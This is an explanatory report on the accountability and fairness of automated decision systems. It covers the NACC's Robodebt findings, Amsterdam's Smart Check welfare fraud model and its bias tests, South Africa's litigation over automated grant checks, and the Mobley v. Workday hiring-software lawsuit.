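In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints from the public, its independent inspector found that the NACC's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle reconsidered the decision, and Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour began an investigation in April 2025. She held the hearings in private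 and published her report on 11 March 2026.

Kilgour found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials in February 2015 that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then had a staff member change the wording to make this appear true. Withnell said he had believed averaging would be used only as a last resort, after an officer had investigated. Kilgour rejected this because Human Services could not have investigated so many cases by hand, and the savings depended on automatic averaging.

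Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to Information Age's summary of the finding, she gave him the false impression that the 2014 legal warning had been about a different proposal.

Kilgour cleared Campbell, Morrison, Human Services' chief lawyer Annette Musolino and another senior Social Services official, Catherine Halbert, of corruption. Under the law she applied, an official's conduct is corrupt if it undermines the honest or impartial use of public powers, or breaches public trust. She agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials ran the scheme, but wrote that even serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

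She did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Her own findings had to be proved only on the balance of probabilities, and some of the key admissions were unusable in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption bodies can force witnesses to incriminate themselves, which helps establish what happened, but prosecutors cannot then use those answers against them. Both officials had also retired from the public service.

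### Did the architects escape?

Monash Lens argues that ministers can evade responsibility by saying that nobody advised them, and that the minister behind Robodebt has not been held fully accountable. The Royal Commission also severely criticised Morrison. In February 2015 he agreed that the scheme needed new legislation, but a few weeks later he took a proposal to Cabinet that said it did not, without asking why. He had also publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials knew that he wanted savings.

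Kilgour thought that Morrison was entitled to rely on the proposal. By signing it, the heads of both departments had in effect guaranteed that they had dealt with the legal questions. Departments often changed their minds while developing a policy, and ministers on the committee had to consider a huge number of proposals in six to eight weeks. She reasoned that if Morrison had asked, Social Services would probably have told him that it now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful. She also accepted his evidence that he had never asked officials to find a way around new legislation.

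Kilgour and the Royal Commission mostly addressed different questions. Kilgour had to decide whether Morrison was dishonest, and she found no evidence that he knew the proposal was misleading. The Royal Commission asked whether he had done his job as a minister. By convention, ministers answer to Parliament for their departments even when they are not personally at fault, but this political duty carries no fixed penalty.

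Still, Kilgour's defence of Morrison also explains how an unlawful scheme got through. The minister relied on the heads of the departments, who relied on their specialists, and Kilgour found that the branch responsible for the scheme had a "profound ignorance of social security law". This is the problem of many hands within a single government. There were fewer organisations to blame without a vendor, but no one person had the job of making sure the scheme was legal.

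Officials can also face discipline without being corrupt. Information Age reports that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the public service. The Royal Commission wanted the law changed so that officials and agency heads could not avoid a disciplinary finding by leaving.

### Reforms by 2026

The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. By February 2026 it had implemented those on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. Budget proposals must now state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that point. The requirement to state whether legislation is needed would not have stopped Robodebt, whose proposal falsely stated that none was, but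 the requirement to include legal advice would have put the 2014 warning in front of Cabinet.

Kilgour considered these changes sufficient, although she thought the most effective safeguard would be a written opinion from an independent lawyer for every such measure. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, as worded, don't require this, so a department that never asks a lawyer would have no advice to attach.

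Another recommendation was for senior staff at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, to spend time in front-line jobs. They still wouldn't depend on the benefits, but they would meet people who do.

Two recommendations dealt directly with automated decisions. The first proposed a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to have a decision reviewed, a plain-language explanation of how the system works, and publication of its rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. That could have exposed Robodebt early, because anyone who has had irregular work can see what is wrong with averaging income. The second proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

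Both recommendations were only for the government to "consider" acting, so it could accept them without promising a law or an auditor. The ministers' statement on Kilgour's report announced neither a law nor an auditor, and Monash Lens was still calling for broader reform of automated government decisions after the report came out.

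## Amsterdam's Smart Check: asking welfare claimants, then overruling them

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the national childcare benefits system. Most of the accused were migrants or the children of migrants. In 2019, the public learned that the government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of claimants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the whole government resigned in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some of the parents had children taken from their homes. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter to parliament, describes measures to help those children.

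The government is still compensating parents. It had completed nearly all its individual assessments by the end of 2025 and then turned to paying for parents' further losses, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. Parents can get an offer about three times faster through the finance ministry's website, but four in five choose the foundation, where they can tell their story. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Eight days later, three members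 of parliament asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could screen welfare claims fairly. It had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that rated applicants on crude factors such as neighbourhood, gender and parenthood. In 2019 it began designing a replacement, Smart Check, and built it in-house, so the city was both builder and buyer. It asked a council representing welfare claimants for advice, carried on when the council told it to stop, and cancelled the system after a live pilot in 2023.

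### How Smart Check chose whom to investigate

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may wait longer for money as a result. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave reporters.

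The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations by having Smart Check take over the caseworker's first screening. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

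*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the system, describes how employees handled flagged applications. One employee decided whether an application deserved an investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. A false positive could therefore take up an applicant's time, intrude on their privacy and cause them worry, but Smart Check, unlike MiDAS, could not issue demands for money.

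The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The training data was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

These details are public because the city gave its code and documents to journalists when they asked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests the journalists designed. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, but the differences did not change the main findings.

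### Whom the first model flagged wrongly

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag 346, 137 of them wrongly. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530, 177 of them wrongly. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was therefore slightly lower for non-Dutch applicants.

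The pattern reverses for people who had done nothing wrong. The percentages imply that there were about 530 of them among the 1,000 Dutch applicants and about 403 among the non-Dutch. The model flagged 137 (26%) of these Dutch applicants and 177 (44%) of the non-Dutch.

The same calculation gives base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Caseworkers normally flagged only 7% of applicants, so the table is useful only for comparing the groups, not for predicting how many ordinary applicants Smart Check would flag. The gap between the base rates may also reflect caseworkers judging foreign applicants more harshly.

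Because the base rates differed, the city could not equalise every measure, the same problem that arose in the COMPAS dispute. It chose to equalise the false positive share, Lighthouse's name for the measure in the last row of the table. City officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. They thought the false discovery rate reflected too much of the model's efficiency and too little of its effect on vulnerable groups.

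This choice was reasonable but left a gap. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong (137 of 403), compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts. Those non-Dutch applicants have the strongest complaint. But the false positive share is much easier to monitor. The city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate also depends on how many of the others did nothing wrong.

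The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone if they had a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely if they were a man. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model could learn between suspicious applications and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

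The gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and in internal tests the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city's bias analysis had not covered parents.

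Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this kind of effect. A model that treats migrants fairly overall may still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect, partly because there is less data on each smaller group.

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a live pilot, which Lighthouse dates to June through August 2023 and the city's register entry dates to April through July. Smart Check led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, so the comparison is only approximate.

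The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low because the model had learned from data in which far more cases deserved investigation. The city could have corrected that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one out of five pilots.

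Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found the algorithm's "enormous bias" very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. He had the power to cancel the system, had seen its error figures, and knew that he might have to defend them. In Michigan and Australia, officials kept their systems running for years after warning signs appeared.

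The city estimated that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff did most of the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the city could have spent the money hiring people to deal with residents personally. The estimate does not include the burden on applicants whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot.

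### What the Participation Council asked for

The Participation Council is an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of the people Smart Check would screen. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after they started work, and met with it twice more. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council wanted to know whether the system would be to their advantage or disadvantage.

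The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to exclude some that could introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council then stopped taking part.

The 3% figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag about 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, they find a problem with roughly 3% of people. At that base rate, a tool can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, but caseworkers face the same base rate. The council's argument counts against Smart Check only if the model causes more needless investigations than caseworkers do. Nobody knew in March 2022 whether it would, because the city did not run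 the first model until May.

The city had several reasons to continue. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. Bodaar believed the existing process harassed people who had done nothing wrong, and wanted to check only those who needed it. De Koning doubted the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He also liked that the city would test the system before deciding whether to keep it.

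These were good reasons to test the model but weaker reasons to test it on live applications. In its earlier trial, the city had experts recheck the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It could have tested the reweighted model on new applications in the same way. It would probably have found the excess flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, before they led to anyone being investigated.

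Elected politicians had no say either. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and IJmker felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

The public register was not much help to claimants. In its entry, the city described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and better than staff at choosing cases, but the pilot supported neither claim. The entry now marks Smart Check as out of use, but it still listed both advantages after an update in September 2025.

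### Did cancelling it help claimants?

Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, and said that the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed Smart Check. The council deserves some credit, but it had not predicted which groups the model would treat unfairly, and people who distrust every such system will be right whenever one fails. De Zwart's warning about reweighting is better evidence of foresight because it was more specific.

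Cancelling Smart Check also put caseworkers back in charge of the first screening, although the city had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model had shown the same biases in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' biases. The city promised a report on these biases but had postponed it several times by 2025. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so.

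A stricter standard for a model is partly justified, because one flawed model affects every applicant, while caseworkers make different mistakes and can be retrained one at a time. The pilot alone gave the city enough reason to return to caseworkers, since the model led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. Cancelling the model probably spared some applicants a needless investigation.

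The city's main failure was that it measured its caseworkers' bias and then did not try to reduce it. It could have tried without any algorithm, for instance by having a second caseworker review a random sample of referrals with the applicant's name and nationality removed.

From the start, Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, fewer demands to document every change in a claimant's life, and less distrust from officials. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. But the city had asked the council to comment on a fraud detector, so these ideas could not influence the project much.

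### When consultation changes a decision

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, officials inform people, consult them or let them give advice, but keep the right to decide. People gain real power only on the upper rungs, where they can negotiate with officials or make decisions themselves.

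Amsterdam's council could only advise. The city accepted its advice on the choice of variables, which disrupted the project little, but rejected its advice to abandon the project. Officials who had already spent two years on a system could be expected to respond this way. If the city had asked claimants in 2019 what was wrong with the welfare process, it might have pursued a different project.

Timing also hurt the council late in the project, because its members had stopped attending by the time the first bias results arrived. They therefore had no part in choosing between a model that wrongly flagged migrants and men and caseworkers who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, although they were well placed to explain how each kind of error affects a household. A city that wants useful advice should consult the same people again when it has results, and pay them for their time.

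Claimants can also notice harms that officials overlook, as Canada's visa applicants did with the burden of waiting. Consulting the applicants could have revealed this burden with little effort.

Smart Check failed because it flagged too many people and the wrong ones. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the Amsterdam reporters that such systems "only work when people buy into them". That is probably true of systems that rely on people's cooperation, but more support from claimants would not have fixed Smart Check's errors.

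Consultation can even make a bad project easier to defend. The city could present feedback from affected people as a safeguard, although those people had asked it to stop the project. Cooper and colleagues raised a related concern, that a builder may later blame the people it consulted. One simple protection is to publish the group's conclusion beside the city's reply, so that readers can see whether the group supported the project.

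A veto would go further, but fifteen people would then be deciding for about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might welcome fewer investigations, and for the taxpayers who fund the system. A veto would also have ended Smart Check before anyone had evidence about it. A better rule might require the elected city council to vote whenever the affected group formally objects. In Amsterdam, that would have led to a public debate in 2022, a year before the council learned of the project. Similar questions arise when frontier AI developers invite public input on their models, because they also keep the final decision.

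### South Africa: claimants who went to court

In South Africa, a claimants' movement asked a court to strike down an automated system already in use. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with little or no income. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks their bank accounts every month and refuses anyone who received more than R624.

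The bank check treats every deposit as income. If a woman with no earnings receives R700 from a neighbour to buy the neighbour's groceries, she loses the grant for that month.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities around the right to social security, began their case in July 2023. In the Pretoria High Court, Judge Twala (2025) ruled in their favour on almost every point. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. The government said applicants should correct their own entries, which Twala called "absurd". SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala concluded that the government kept using both checks to reduce the number of people it had to pay.

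As in Michigan, the state saved money through its own errors. The government argued that ignoring irregular deposits could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant. That may be a good reason to set a lower budget openly, but it does not justify refusing people who meet the published rules.

Twala declared the automated bank and database checks invalid and ordered the government to accept applications in person. He also ruled that people could use new evidence when appealing a refusal, which the rules had prohibited. The government had conceded during the case that the appeals process was too narrow.

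Nobody knows exactly how many eligible people the checks exclude. The claimants cited a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate predates the 2022 rules and depends on how out of date the unemployment records were. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the updated digital process. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so automation cannot explain the whole decline.

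The Department of Social Development's *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* announced an appeal, which the Supreme Court of Appeal heard on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government's lawyers defended the checks as a necessary protection against fraud. They said the system included about 15 million people, and that replacing automation with human review would cause "administrative paralysis". They accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. One judge asked why SASSA's offices could not help applicants who could not use electronic platforms.

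The claimants' lawyer replied that people file about a million appeals a month and that 99% of them fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges*). That figure is ambiguous, because nearly all appeals would fail if the original refusals were correct or if the appeal merely repeated the check that had caused the error. The Global Center on AI Governance, which was not a party but addressed the court, argued that people refused by an automated system need individual reasons they can understand. Such reasons would help to settle whether the refusals were correct, because an applicant who knew which deposit or record had caused the refusal could show whether it was a mistake.

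Unlike Amsterdam's council, South African claimants who went to court could make the government answer their evidence and could ask a judge for binding orders. Twala quoted an earlier Constitutional Court judgment in which having to explain a policy "shone a bright, cold light" on its flaws. The claimants could also rely on a constitutional right to social assistance, which claimants in many countries do not have.

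But litigation is slow. Gilman complains that courts in American benefits cases award remedies years after the harm. Amsterdam's council got variables removed within six months, while three years after the South African case began, the government was still defending online-only applications and monthly bank checks that the High Court had declared invalid.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The department has drafted a permanent income support policy to replace it, but the National Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. Officials expect to have to revise the new policy as well if the claimants win.

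## Mobley v. Workday: can a rejected applicant sue the maker of the hiring tool?

Workday, an American software company, sells a platform that employers use to collect, sort and answer job applications. Derek Mobley applied through it for more than 100 jobs and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination. Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case, has held that the maker of a hiring tool can be liable as the employers' agent. As of November 2026, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

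### What the employer sets and what the software decides

Someone who clicks on a job advert may land on a Workday page within the employer's website, where they create an account and upload a résumé. Some employers add a personality test. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as over 356 million applications and over 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

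The employer writes the job posting and chooses which AI features to switch on. The lawsuit now centres on three:

- Candidate Skills Match picks out the skills in the posting and in the applicant's résumé, and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might consider for a new opening.

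When an employer turns on Candidate Skills Match, Workday's software identifies the skills in each résumé and grades how well they match the job. Mobley alleges that applicants can advance only if they get past the software, and his complaint quotes Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Workday says that recruiters decide whom to reject and can ignore the grades. The grades could still matter a great deal, because a recruiter who has 300 applications and opens only the 40 graded "strong" has in effect let the software reject the other 260.

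### Who loses when the tool rejects a good applicant

Suppose 200 people apply for one job, 20 of them would do it equally well, and the tool gives ten of those 20 a low grade. The employer loses nothing, because it can hire one of the ten good candidates who remain. The ten with low grades had a 1-in-20 chance of the job and now have none. The error does not reduce the number of people in work, because somebody else gets the job, so one false rejection usually does less harm than a false fraud accusation. The harm becomes serious when the same people are rejected every time, or when they are rejected because of their age or race.

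The employer seldom learns that the tool rejected a good applicant, because it sees only how the people it hired perform. The applicant usually gets a short rejection or no reply, so has nothing specific to complain about. The vendor hears mainly from employers, who are satisfied because they have filled their vacancies. Unless someone sues, the employer and the vendor bear almost none of the harm.

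When employers share a hiring tool, its errors can fall on fewer people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If they judge independently, a suitable person who applies to all ten has about one chance in ten million of being rejected by every one. If they all use one tool that misreads the same line of a résumé in the same way, all ten will reject the same 20% of suitable applicants. Each employer's error rate is the same either way, so none of them would notice. Workday's customers probably fall between these two cases, because the software compares a résumé with a different posting each time and many employers leave the AI features off.

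Mobley's own record is suggestive but not conclusive. If every application had the platform's average chance of an offer, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But that average mixes easy jobs with competitive ones, and at a 2% chance per application, 13% of people would get no offer in 100 tries. The rejections also don't show whether software or recruiters turned him down.

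### Does Workday screen its own applicants this way?

The plaintiffs alleged in 2026 that Workday had used the same procedures to choose its own employees, which would make it liable as a direct employer. Lin struck out this theory because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She did not decide whether the allegation was true.

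In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Workday to produce the workforce records it files with the federal government, including its EEO-1 reports, which count staff by race and sex. The court thought these records were relevant to what Workday knew about possible demographic disparities when using its AI tools, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The records would show the makeup of Workday's workforce, but not whether software or recruiters produced it.

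Even if Workday uses its own products, its engineers would learn little about false rejections, because the people a hiring tool wrongly rejects never join the company. The tool might screen engineers who apply for another job at the company, but they would already have a salary and colleagues who can vouch for them.

### How the vendor became an "agent"

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

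Mobley sued under four federal laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 bans intentional race discrimination in contracts, including employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex and other traits, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people over 40, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. The last three apply to employers and employment agencies, and Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that he had not said whether the tools screened people by the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture.

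Mobley's second complaint added the argument that Workday was the employers' agent. Title VII and the age and disability laws all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin accepted the argument in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Other federal courts had already held outside companies liable when an employer handed them one of its traditional functions. One such company had administered pensions using life-expectancy tables that led to lower payments for women. Lin reasoned that the company should not escape liability if it had instead sold the employer software that did the same calculation. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are also traditional functions of an employer.

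She excluded vendors whose products take no part in the decision. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet software nor the company whose email service delivers the rejections is the employer's agent.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, it seemed nobody would be liable. Lin called this the gap that the agency theory is meant to fill.

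That gap is narrower than it sounds, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing that a tool is biased or intending to discriminate. Disparate impact is a legal claim that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The plaintiff has to show a significant disparity and identify the practice that caused it. An applicant could therefore sue each employer that used a biased tool, but someone rejected by 100 employers would have only one data point against each. The pattern becomes visible only in a case against the company whose software they all used.

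Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know that its tool disadvantages a group without intending that result. She also rejected the employment agency theory for good, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She made these rulings before either side had presented evidence, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

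### The collective of applicants over 40

In May 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of others. A collective action includes only people who choose to join, and at this stage certification merely allows the court to notify them. It is open to anyone aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 if:

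- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday argued that nobody could qualify because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as the denial of a recommendation. Workday also said that applicants' qualifications differed too much and that employers used the features differently. Lin thought the applicants all shared the central question of whether the AI puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. The applicants could seek a court order changing the system without showing that they would have been hired, because the injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. A claim for money might require more proof.

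The widely repeated figure of 1.1 billion applications also comes from this ruling, which quotes Workday's filing that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" over the period. Cheng-chi Chang, a legal scholar at New York University, describes them as applications that Workday processed, but the filing counts only rejections. One person can send many applications, and the total includes rejections by recruiters who never used the AI features, so the figure is not a count of people rejected by AI. Workday cited the number to argue that the collective would be unmanageably large, and Lin answered that it did not account for the limits on who could join.

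In July 2025 she extended the collective to people whom Spotlight or Fetch had assessed. Those features came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, and Workday had objected that they were a separate product.

### The rulings of 2026

Mobley's lawyers then added plaintiffs and claims. In January 2026, Lin questioned whether the lawyers could represent a class, saying the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

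In March the judge rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law lets existing employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the judge also sent back two other sets of claims for more detail. The plaintiffs had to show that their claims under California law were connected to the state, and a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer had to explain how software could have detected either.

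The plaintiffs supplied both. In June Lin allowed the California claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, wherever the applicant lives. Workday had not disputed that it does this work there, HR Dive reports. Lin also let the disability claim proceed on the theory that software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. Workday responded that its tools "do not make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and look only at qualifications, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

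The 29 May discovery ruling may affect the outcome more than any of these, because it limits the evidence. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) describes two decisions in Workday's favour. Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts make the data the customers' property. It can also withhold the data from its internal bias tests under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers selected what to test and used the results to give legal advice.

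The plaintiffs therefore have to prove a statistical disparity without the vendor's statistics. They can demand data from employers, but there are hundreds of employers to ask. The ruling also gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. Workday publicly calls its testing rigorous, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data behind the tests it ran with its lawyers. The privilege has some justification, because a company that had to disclose every bad result might decide not to test, just as Australian officials let a request for legal advice on Robodebt lapse. A legal duty to publish an independent audit would avoid that problem, but New York City's attempt to impose one led to few published audits.

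On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so certification could make Workday pay for more of the harm. Just over 15,000 people have joined the age collective. If a million were eligible, compensating those 15,000 in full would cover 1.5% of the people eligible.

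Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny sets out its main arguments:

- Each employer configures the features for itself and decides whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the hiring job by job.
- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI ever assessed them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
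- The plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point somewhat weakens the plaintiffs' case because it suggests that more than 80% of those employers were not using the disputed features at all. It does not show that the features are harmless. Most applications fail with or without AI, so the useful comparison is between the rates at which older and younger applicants fail in each group of employers. The second and third points result partly from secrecy. Employers rarely tell applicants whether software has graded them, and in 2025 Lin expected that graduation years could stand in for age. Still, the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

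### Is Workday under the employers' control?

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) offers the fullest defence of Lin's theory. Congress did not define "agent". The Supreme Court held in 1992 that when a statute leaves a term undefined and the term has a settled meaning in judge-made common law, courts should presume that Congress intended that meaning. Lawyers usually look for it in the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the case law. Under the Restatement, the agent and the principal must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

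The control requirement causes the difficulty. An employer cannot see or direct how Workday's software arrives at a grade, so Workday looks more like an independent supplier. Chang answers that the Restatement's test is whether the employer has a right of control, even if it seldom uses it. Employers have handed over only the moment-to-moment screening, and they can still switch features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule the software on any applicant and end the contract.

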